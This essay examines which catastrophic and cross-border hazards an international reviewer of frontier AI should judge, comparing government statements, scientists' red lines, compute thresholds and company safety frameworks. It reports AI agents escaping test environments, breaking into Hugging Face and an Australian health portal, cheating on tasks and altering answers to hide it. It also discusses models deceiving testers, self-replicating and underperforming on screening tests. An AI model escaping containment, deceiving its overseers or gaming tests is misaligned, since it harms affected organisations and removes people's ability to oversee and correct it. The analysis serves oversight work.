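# Which catastrophic and cross-border risks an international reviewer of frontier AI should judge

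## What an international reviewer is and what its mandate must settle

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems write software, reason about science and increasingly act on their own across the internet. A handful of companies build them, chiefly in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere have little say over what those companies train or release, and in September 2026 a group of them asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland published their joint text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries, with Finland signing twice. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government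 publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later; the text stayed open for other leaders to join.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. France and the United Kingdom were not hostile to the idea, since France convened a UN meeting on the subject that same week and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20. The absence of the United States and China matters more because they produce most of the models in question, while the call came largely from countries that are affected by these models but do not develop them.

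The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

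A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers a duty once a model reaches it. For example, a hypothetical rule might require developers to notify other governments before releasing a model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Such a rule needs an ability (breaking into networks), a level (well-defended ones, unaided) and a duty (notification). The September signatories stated a duty, that states should convene, but no ability or level. They came closest when they remarked that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, but that remark describes past events and sets no threshold for future models. The gap was not new, since governments had discussed such thresholds at Seoul in 2024.

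### Two keys and a division of subjects

An international reviewer is a body that states set up to judge frontier models, or the training runs that produce them, against agreed risks. Its mandate is the set of risks it may judge. Its powers could range from weak to strong. The September signatories had in mind a body that calls states together, which is near the weak end. Dual-key approval, under which a model or training run needs consent from both a national regulator and the international reviewer, is near the strong end. The term comes from missile launch procedures, in which two officers must each turn a key.

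Two regulators reviewing an AI model could check many things, so somebody has to decide who checks what, unlike in the missile case, where both officers check the same order. Suppose both regulators examine whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. They compete for the same few biologists, need the same secure access to the model, and may give the developer conflicting rulings. Suppose instead that neither examines whether the model could disrupt the machinery of a power grid, because the national regulator considers this an international matter and the international reviewer's mandate leaves it out. Both approve the model, and the company releases it while everyone involved believes that somebody has checked for this risk.

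A gap in coverage is worse than an overlap. Duplicate testing takes extra time and money, but states may want it for very grave hazards because a second team can catch what the first one missed, whereas a gap has no benefit. A dual-key agreement therefore needs a division of subjects, a written statement of which risks belong to the national regulator, which to the reviewer, and which to both. One plausible principle is to give the reviewer the risks that a national regulator has least reason to weigh. A regulator answers to its own government and public, so even a competent and honest one may approve a model if the benefits fall at home and the damage falls abroad.

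### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after the call appeared, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council had never before met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the technology falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The case had become more concrete in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own timeline, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears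 AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, lists about 17,600 actions over five days.

The invited speakers came closest to agreeing on the risk of loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared that capabilities might accelerate beyond what developers can control.

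Deliberate misuse came next. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio gave the example of terrorists. Amodei gave the example of biological weapons, and wanted states to prohibit using AI to develop them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke as the victim of a cyberattack and was the least inclined to treat powerful AI itself as the main danger. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), his biggest worry is "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and the rest. Bengio also listed concentration of power as a risk, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

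The speakers disagreed more about the remedy. Bengio wanted states to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, with developers proving to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Altman and Amodei asked for less, mainly common standards for measuring capabilities and a system for reporting incidents. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but held that each state should set its own controls. China, by contrast, is not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though Fu Cong also warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides.

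The United States rejected the idea of a new body. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control justified neither a pause in development nor a "new global governance structure", ABC News reported. His reason was that America wants its allies and partners to share in the benefits. The day before, President Trump had said that he "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he means to encourage the technology while keeping the American lead in it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). US officials had taken similar positions earlier. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June an under secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, argued that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction.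 The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios telling a UN meeting in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

These reasons concern lost growth, lost advantage and who gets to decide, and they could all hold even if the hazards are real. They weigh most heavily against a reviewer that could hold up any model on any ground, and much less against one confined to a few catastrophes that no government wants. Washington does not refuse every agreement on AI either. The Center on International Cooperation noted a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents during the same period. According to the Center, Kratsios said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A short, fixed mandate would answer part of that complaint, but not the objection to having a new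 institution at all.

### How harm crosses a border

Cross-border harm is harm in one state that arises from a model developed, released or run in another. It can occur in at least three ways, and a national regulator is poorly positioned to address each of them for a different reason.

One way harm can cross borders is by physical spread. In February 2003 a doctor infected with SARS spent a night at a hotel in Hong Kong. Other guests carried the virus to Singapore, Vietnam and Canada, and within months it had reached more than two dozen countries. That outbreak was natural, but a pathogen made with the help of an AI model would spread the same way, and nobody could predict where people would die from where the developer or the attacker was based.

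Another is network reach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website for health data, and accessed both public and non-public files. The damage seems to have been slight. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But the public heard of it only in September, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). An American company's system had entered an Australian government's computers, and that government depended on the company to disclose the breach. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other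 computers and keeps itself running without human approval, would use this route too, and each of those computers could be in a different country.

The last route is copying the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Anyone can download the file of an open-weight model, and thieves can take a file that its developer meant to keep. Hugging Face's defence is a benign example of a model made in one country being used in another. Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Council the company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because it faced fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This helped a defender, but it also means that the restrictions American developers had chosen for their own products did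 not determine what an American company could do with AI. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A reviewer that wants a say over such a model must therefore have that say before release, and a state that allows the release has in practice decided for every other state.

### Five questions for any list of risks

States could write a mandate as a hazard list or as a general test. A hazard list names the risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. A general test sets criteria, such as severity and spread, and covers any risk that meets them. With a list, governments know what they have agreed to and testers know what to test for, but a danger that nobody foresaw falls outside it. A general test can cover unforeseen dangers, but people have to argue each time about whether the criteria apply. Either way, the drafters have to answer the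 same five questions, which apply equally to a developer's safety policy or a national law.

1. How severe must the harm be? The floor could be a number of deaths, a sum of money, or damage that nobody can reverse. A high floor keeps the reviewer's caseload small and its purpose hard to dispute. The Medicare breach would fall far below any floor that deserved the word "catastrophic". The same skill turned on a hospital's working systems might not, so the drafters must also say whether the floor applies to harm that has happened or to the harm that an ability makes possible.

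2. Must the harm cross a border? A faulty AI system that miscalculates one country's welfare payments is a matter for that country, however much misery it causes. The criterion sorts such cases well. It sorts less well where a developer publishes the weights, because then almost any dangerous ability could do harm abroad, and "could cross a border" excludes very little.

3. How much must the AI add? Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can complete some dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 in 100 with the model as well. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Now a slightly better model appears, with which 27 succeed. If the testers count last year's model among the "other available tools", the new one adds only 2 points and looks harmless, and a long run of such models could carry the figure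 very high without any one of them crossing a threshold. A mandate that relies on uplift therefore has to fix the baseline. It also needs something else for cases like the Medicare breach if, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, the agent was acting on its own and there was no human attacker to help.

4. Can a reviewer measure it? A threshold that no test can detect leaves the reviewer with opinions. Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the reviewer must show that a model is dangerous, an unmeasurable hazard lets every model through. If the developer must show that the model is safe, as Bengio proposed, the same hazard could stop every model. Drafters who leave a vague risk in the mandate are choosing between these outcomes, perhaps without noticing.

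5. Who may change the list? Models improve within months and treaties take years, so a hazard list with no means of amendment will soon be out of date. If every member must consent to a change, any one of them can block it. If a panel of experts can add a hazard by itself, the list keeps up, but governments find themselves under duties that they never negotiated, which is close to the drift that Kratsios objected to. A general test does not escape the problem. Somebody still has to rule that a new danger meets the criteria, and a state that dislikes the ruling will want to know who gave them the authority.

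## Thresholds and red lines proposed between states since 2024

Governments came closest to naming dangerous capabilities at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The 27 countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, none of which joined the September 2026 call. China sent officials and took part in the safety discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

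### Two severe risks and no levels

The ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" in two ways. It could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. It could also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

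The ministers' wording on weapons covers only capability, meaning what a model can do. Their wording on oversight covers "capability or propensity", where propensity means what a model tends to do without being asked. Testers can establish a capability by getting the model to perform a task once. To establish a propensity, they have to find out how often the model does something and whether it behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

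The statement does not mention cyberattacks, and it covers nuclear weapons only by reference to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which concerns weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-state actors. The wording on weapons does not cover a government that uses a model in its own weapons programme. The ministers did not claim that their two risks were the only ones, but nobody has to treat any other risk as included. They also accepted a role in managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out military systems and models that a company uses only in-house, although their sentence on thresholds has no such limit.

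The ministers specified only one of the three parts of a capability threshold, the ability. They did not define how much help counts as meaningful, what baseline to measure it against, or how much harm makes a risk severe, and they set no obligations for when a threshold is crossed.

### The thresholds promised for Paris

The ministers planned to set the levels later, working with companies, academics and civil society to identify the points at which risks would become severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government announcement that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together to identify where risks become severe. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe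 and the Middle East had signed their own commitments the day before.

*AI risk thresholds*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed interim thresholds based on three abilities of an AI system: helping with biological synthesis, replicating itself, and altering and improving its own code. CFG wanted to combine these with a limit on computing power. It argued that regulators in radiology and food safety had relied on expert consensus when data were scarce, and that governments could do the same for AI.

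The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened a discussion among experts in Paris. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' account, describes a comparison with aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Several participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because the systems are new and general-purpose and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process" and ended with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

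Governments published no agreement on shared thresholds afterwards. By September 2026, the companies had published their own thresholds, and a different group of governments was asking for an institution to act on shared ones, which still did not exist.

### What 166 experts wanted from a threshold

Part of the difficulty is that a threshold can take several forms. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts which forms they favoured. The researchers invited 379 people in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents came in fairly even numbers from universities, government, business and civil society. They could score each of 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly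 agree).

Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and internationally harmonised (1.14). They rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, by governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). These results are encouraging for an international reviewer, though states don't usually write treaties through such panels.

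Participants outside the private sector strongly agreed that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body (1.33), while private-sector participants agreed only mildly (0.5), a difference hidden by the overall average. The two groups differed more over using computing power to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which private-sector participants slightly opposed (−0.17) and the others supported (0.79). Almost everyone agreed that computing power should not by itself decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

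About 61% of the participants who gave a country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, so the survey is weak evidence of what the rest of the world would accept. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. More importantly for a mandate, none of the 13 questions covered which hazards should have a threshold.

### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

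Scientists had tried to answer that question two months before the Seoul summit. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Schuett and colleagues define a red line as marking a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it. Reaching an ordinary capability threshold requires only better safeguards.

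In 2025, campaigners issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It names hazards but leaves governments to decide where to draw the lines.

| Hazard | Seoul ministers | Beijing scientists | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningful help to non-state actors | Substantial help to anyone in designing weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons convention | Engineered pandemics |
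| Nuclear weapons | No separate risk | Included among weapons of mass destruction | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Not named | Autonomous attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Not named, though "security concerns" could include them |
| Replication and self-improvement | Replication and adaptation without human approval | Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | General warning about losing human control |
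| Power seeking | Not named | Actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence | Not named |
| Deception | A means of evading oversight | Consistently misleading designers or regulators about the other four lines | Cited as behaviour that some systems already show |
| Disinformation and mass manipulation | Not named | Not named | Named, with children singled out |
| Mass unemployment and human rights violations | Not named | Not named | Named |

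The Beijing line on weapons is wider than the ministers' wording because it applies to any user, including a state's weapons laboratory. But its uplift test covers only designing a weapon, while the ministers also listed producing and acquiring one, which could be harder for many attackers.

The scientists' red line on cyberattacks comes close to setting a minimum level of harm, "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but it covers only attacks that an AI system executes by itself. A criminal gang that used a model at every step but gave the orders would not cross it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without such orders. Whether they crossed the red line depends on the financial losses from the five-day intrusion and on whether a reviewer counts damaged trust as "equivalent harm".

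The red line on replication covers the creation of new systems at least as capable as the original, and it requires human "approval and assistance". These terms have become more important as AI does more of the research on its own successors. On a literal reading, a laboratory has crossed the line if its models design the next model and people only approve it. The red line on power seeking is the vaguest of the five. An agent that rents extra computers to finish a job has increased its power a little, and somebody would have to decide when such an increase becomes undue.

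The red line on deception is needed to enforce the other four, because a clean test result is not evidence of safety if the model can reliably fool its testers. The scientists therefore placed the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio later did before the Security Council.

The Beijing statement also gave the international body a different role. Domestic regulators would enforce the lines, and an international audit would check whether their rules met a common standard. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, kept this arrangement and had developers prove their case to domestic authorities. An international reviewer of this kind would judge regulators. It would still need a hazard list to know what regulators were meant to look for, but it would need far fewer testers than a body that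 must also approve every model.

The Global Call is harder to turn into a mandate because it includes mass unemployment. That may be as serious as anything on the scientists' list, but it would result from decisions by many employers using many models, and no test of a single model before release could detect it. A reviewer asked to judge it would have either nothing to measure or a pretext for blocking any model. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has the same problem. It records seven areas that participants raised at an expert meeting, without full consensus. Four were familiar: loss of control, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The others were autonomous control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights and justice. States guard their weapons programmes closely,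 so a list that includes those programmes will probably lose the support of the governments whose consent it most needs.

### What China has put in writing

China is absent from the Seoul statement, but it has set out its position in its own texts. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) was written by a Chinese-led group whose co-leads are the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The group lists the Chinese government's texts, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework and a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It describes them as addressing the risk that people lose control of the technology, which the Seoul ministers also recognised. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the group wants the whole system to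 centre on the United Nations.

Their idea of risk is much broader than catastrophe. They cite a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% of these concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability, and very few of the incidents can have been catastrophes. They also treat export controls and "technological blockades" as part of the problem, because these reduce countries' willingness to cooperate. A short list of catastrophes would not address that grievance, and Beijing might want something in return for accepting such a list.

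There are signs that it would accept one. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and enthusiasm at a meeting doesn't commit officials to anything. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, takes this as evidence that the two powers share a few fears. The ministers at Seoul also had terrorists in mind when they wrote of "non-state actors", and governments agree more easily about other people's weapons than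 about their own.

### Selecting models and naming hazards

A reviewer needs a list of hazards to look for, but must also choose which models to examine, because developers release far more than any body could test in depth. A treaty could send every model above a certain size to the reviewer, who would then check whether it helps with weapons or escapes oversight. Exceeding that size would not itself be a violation, just as a high income may lead to a tax audit but is not an offence. Testers waste time on harmless models if the drafters set the size too low, while setting it too high leaves a dangerous model unexamined, however good the hazard list is.

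Most draft treaties select models by computing power, measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, explains that this measure is attractive because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and because the specialised chips are hard to hide when few firms make them. The proposed thresholds vary widely. The lowest in the review is 10^21 FLOP and the highest starting point is 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

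The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend uses computing power only as an "initial filter". National safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and audit each model above it. States would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. Those three categories cover nearly everything that could go wrong with a model, so the test is close to a general one. The institutes would decide case by case what is unacceptable, and a government whose company had to stop would find little in the treaty to cite against the decision.

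Computing power plays a larger role in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. To make this verifiable, it would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The ban depends only on computing power, so nobody would examine a model above the limit for particular hazards. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence most, and they do not believe that a regulator could test for it in time. They set the limit low because,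 as they admit, nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous system.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, began from the other end in a compact that it planned to launch in Geneva in July 2026. According to GCSP, it names four dangers:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
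- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control

It chooses which models to examine only after that. It suggests a range of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations, together with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. China's TC260 standards framework has a tier for advanced systems at a similar level.

The article calls these dangers "the four risks nobody disputes", which overstates the agreement. The ministers at Seoul mentioned manipulation only as a way to evade oversight, and the Beijing scientists set no red line against mass persuasion. The article also describes the fourth danger as the most debated. Help with biological and chemical weapons comes closest to general agreement, followed by loss of control, though the wording varies. The compact's method is still more useful for a limited mandate, because a state can see in advance what its companies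 will have to answer for.

### Does computing power still pick out the right models?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quoted Kaplan's further remark that many had used "considerably less" and noted a clarification that the figure includes the later training stages. This puts the compact's band in doubt, because a reviewer that examined only models above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the year's releases from a leading developer. The compact's second condition, on capabilities, would not have brought those models under review if a model has to meet both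 conditions.

The main cause is better algorithms, which get more ability out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain at about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a threshold must shrink by the same factor each year to keep catching the same ability:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

With g = 6, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A treaty that took two years to ratify would enter into force with a threshold 36 times too high. Verification also becomes harder because, as another LessWrong user pointed out in the same discussion, a dangerous model that needs fewer chips is easier to train in secret.

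Vladimir Nesov, answering backslashN, observed that Kaplan had written about "most" Claude models. Defenders of computing thresholds can therefore reasonably reply that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the threshold still covers the models that matter if the gravest capabilities appear only at that size. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods do the same work with a third of that, so matching it would still take 10^26. These numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, one more gain of the same size would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10^25, well below the band.

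The other defence is to choose a lower number and keep changing it. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit, so it isn't evidence that Claude models would fall below thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 operations. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed provide for revision at least once a year, and one pair of researchers wanted it every couple of months. But a low threshold also catches many less capable models. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, and both were far behind the frontier by late 2026. A low threshold is tolerable as an initial filter, since a quick test would clear most such models, but a ban set at that level would do a lot of harm by prohibiting them too.

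Several researchers have looked for a better measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and so reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. A commentator from the testing organisation METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called it "directionally much better than just compute". But Kaplan pointed out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into networks with no change in its pretraining loss. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and disclose how much goes into improving capabilities.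 This would help to slow a company down, but it would not help a reviewer decide which of the company's models to examine.

The Beijing scientists had suggested a simpler fix in 2024, when they asked governments to register models above "compute or capability thresholds". The reviewer would then still examine a model that needed little computing power if it performed well enough. Measuring performance requires testing, so the reviewer would need an inexpensive screening test that every serious developer runs, and a way to catch developers who make their models underperform on it.

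## The capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Governments did not specify threshold levels at Seoul, and the companies set their own. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published a frontier safety framework, which is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds one. These documents contain the most exact wording that a treaty drafter could borrow. But each company judges its own models against its thresholds and may change those thresholds whenever it likes.

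Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, from July 2026. OpenAI still applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026, when it placed a model at the framework's highest level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company had promised a revision of the framework, which is still to come (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written under headings from European law, but it called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

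### Thresholds side by side

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High ability makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, while a Critical ability creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Anthropic doesn't grade its thresholds this way. Its standard safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, constant searches for ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

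| Hazard | Developer and ability | Actor assumed | Baseline | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic: significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Novices with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None given | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| | OpenAI, High: meaningful help to create a known threat | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
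| New biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic: stands in for one of the few hundred leading specialists | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Safeguards as strong as ASL-3 over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| | OpenAI, Critical: helps develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | An expert, or the model itself | None given | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
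| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Any attacker, or the model itself | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Tighter security, and safeguards against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour |
| | OpenAI, Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and runs new kinds of attack | The model itself, perhaps on someone's orders | None given | A halt, as above |
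| AI research | Anthropic: replaces the whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | The model itself | The pace without significant help from AI | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, an outside review and in some cases a delay |
| | OpenAI, High: equals a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher | The model as assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Tighter security |
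| | OpenAI, Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | The model itself | The pace of 2024 | A halt, as above |
| Sabotage by a trusted AI system | Anthropic: could plausibly do hidden damage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | The model itself | None given | A public account of its abilities, tendencies and monitoring |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has none for sabotage, although it requires a report on safeguards against misbehaviour once a model reaches High or Critical in any area. Neither company has a threshold for a state that uses a model in its own weapons programme. Anthropic added one for help to "moderately resourced" state programmes in March 2025, but the current policy no longer includes it. The ministers at Seoul had also left states out.

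OpenAI's Critical thresholds call for a halt to development, but the company can end the halt itself by writing down a standard and meeting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review from 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out that standard. Anthropic promises to delay work as needed on a model past its AI research threshold, but only in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its rivals at that capability level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

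The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Its weapons threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, so it covers more than lone novices. It measures the model's contribution as additional expected harm on a severe scale, and reaching a threshold leads to a review of the safety case before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, published a Chinese counterpart in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control, and sets two lines for each. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment, which is a firmer rule than Anthropic's. Both frameworks also cover manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from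 its list.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a reviewer tests an imaginary model, M, with 100 volunteers who have science degrees but have never handled pathogens. They attempt harmless laboratory work that resembles making a known biological weapon. Ten succeed with the tools of 2021, and 40 succeed with M. A second exercise tests whether they could plan how to deploy such a weapon, and M makes no difference to the results.

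M has very probably reached OpenAI's High threshold, because the volunteers are novices, the uplift is 30 percentage points, and the threshold requires only that they can create a known threat. Anthropic's threshold requires help to create or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it. A strict reader would say that M has not reached this threshold because it doesn't help with deployment. A more cautious reader would reply that helping someone past the laboratory stage is significant help with the whole project. The text supports either reading, and the company that built the model chooses which to apply.

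The choice of baseline could also lead to different verdicts. Suppose that 33 of the volunteers would succeed with an open-weight model that anyone can already download. OpenAI's baseline is fixed to a date, so this model doesn't affect it and the uplift is still 30 points. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, so a developer applying its wording could compare M with the open-weight model, find an uplift of 7 points and deny that this is significant.

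A stronger model might run an automated laboratory and make a known, legally regulated pathogen without human help. OpenAI would classify this model as Critical and stop development. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons wouldn't apply because the pathogen is already known. The model would count at most as help with known weapons, and Anthropic would continue work under its existing safeguards. Under a treaty that required states to convene whenever a model crossed its developer's own threshold, states would meet about this model if OpenAI had built it, but might never hear of it if Anthropic had.

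### How the lists changed

OpenAI's first list, in a draft of December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The 2025 list covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and because the company thought many of the problems needed a society-wide response. It now handles persuasion through its rules for users, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, according to Fortune (2025).

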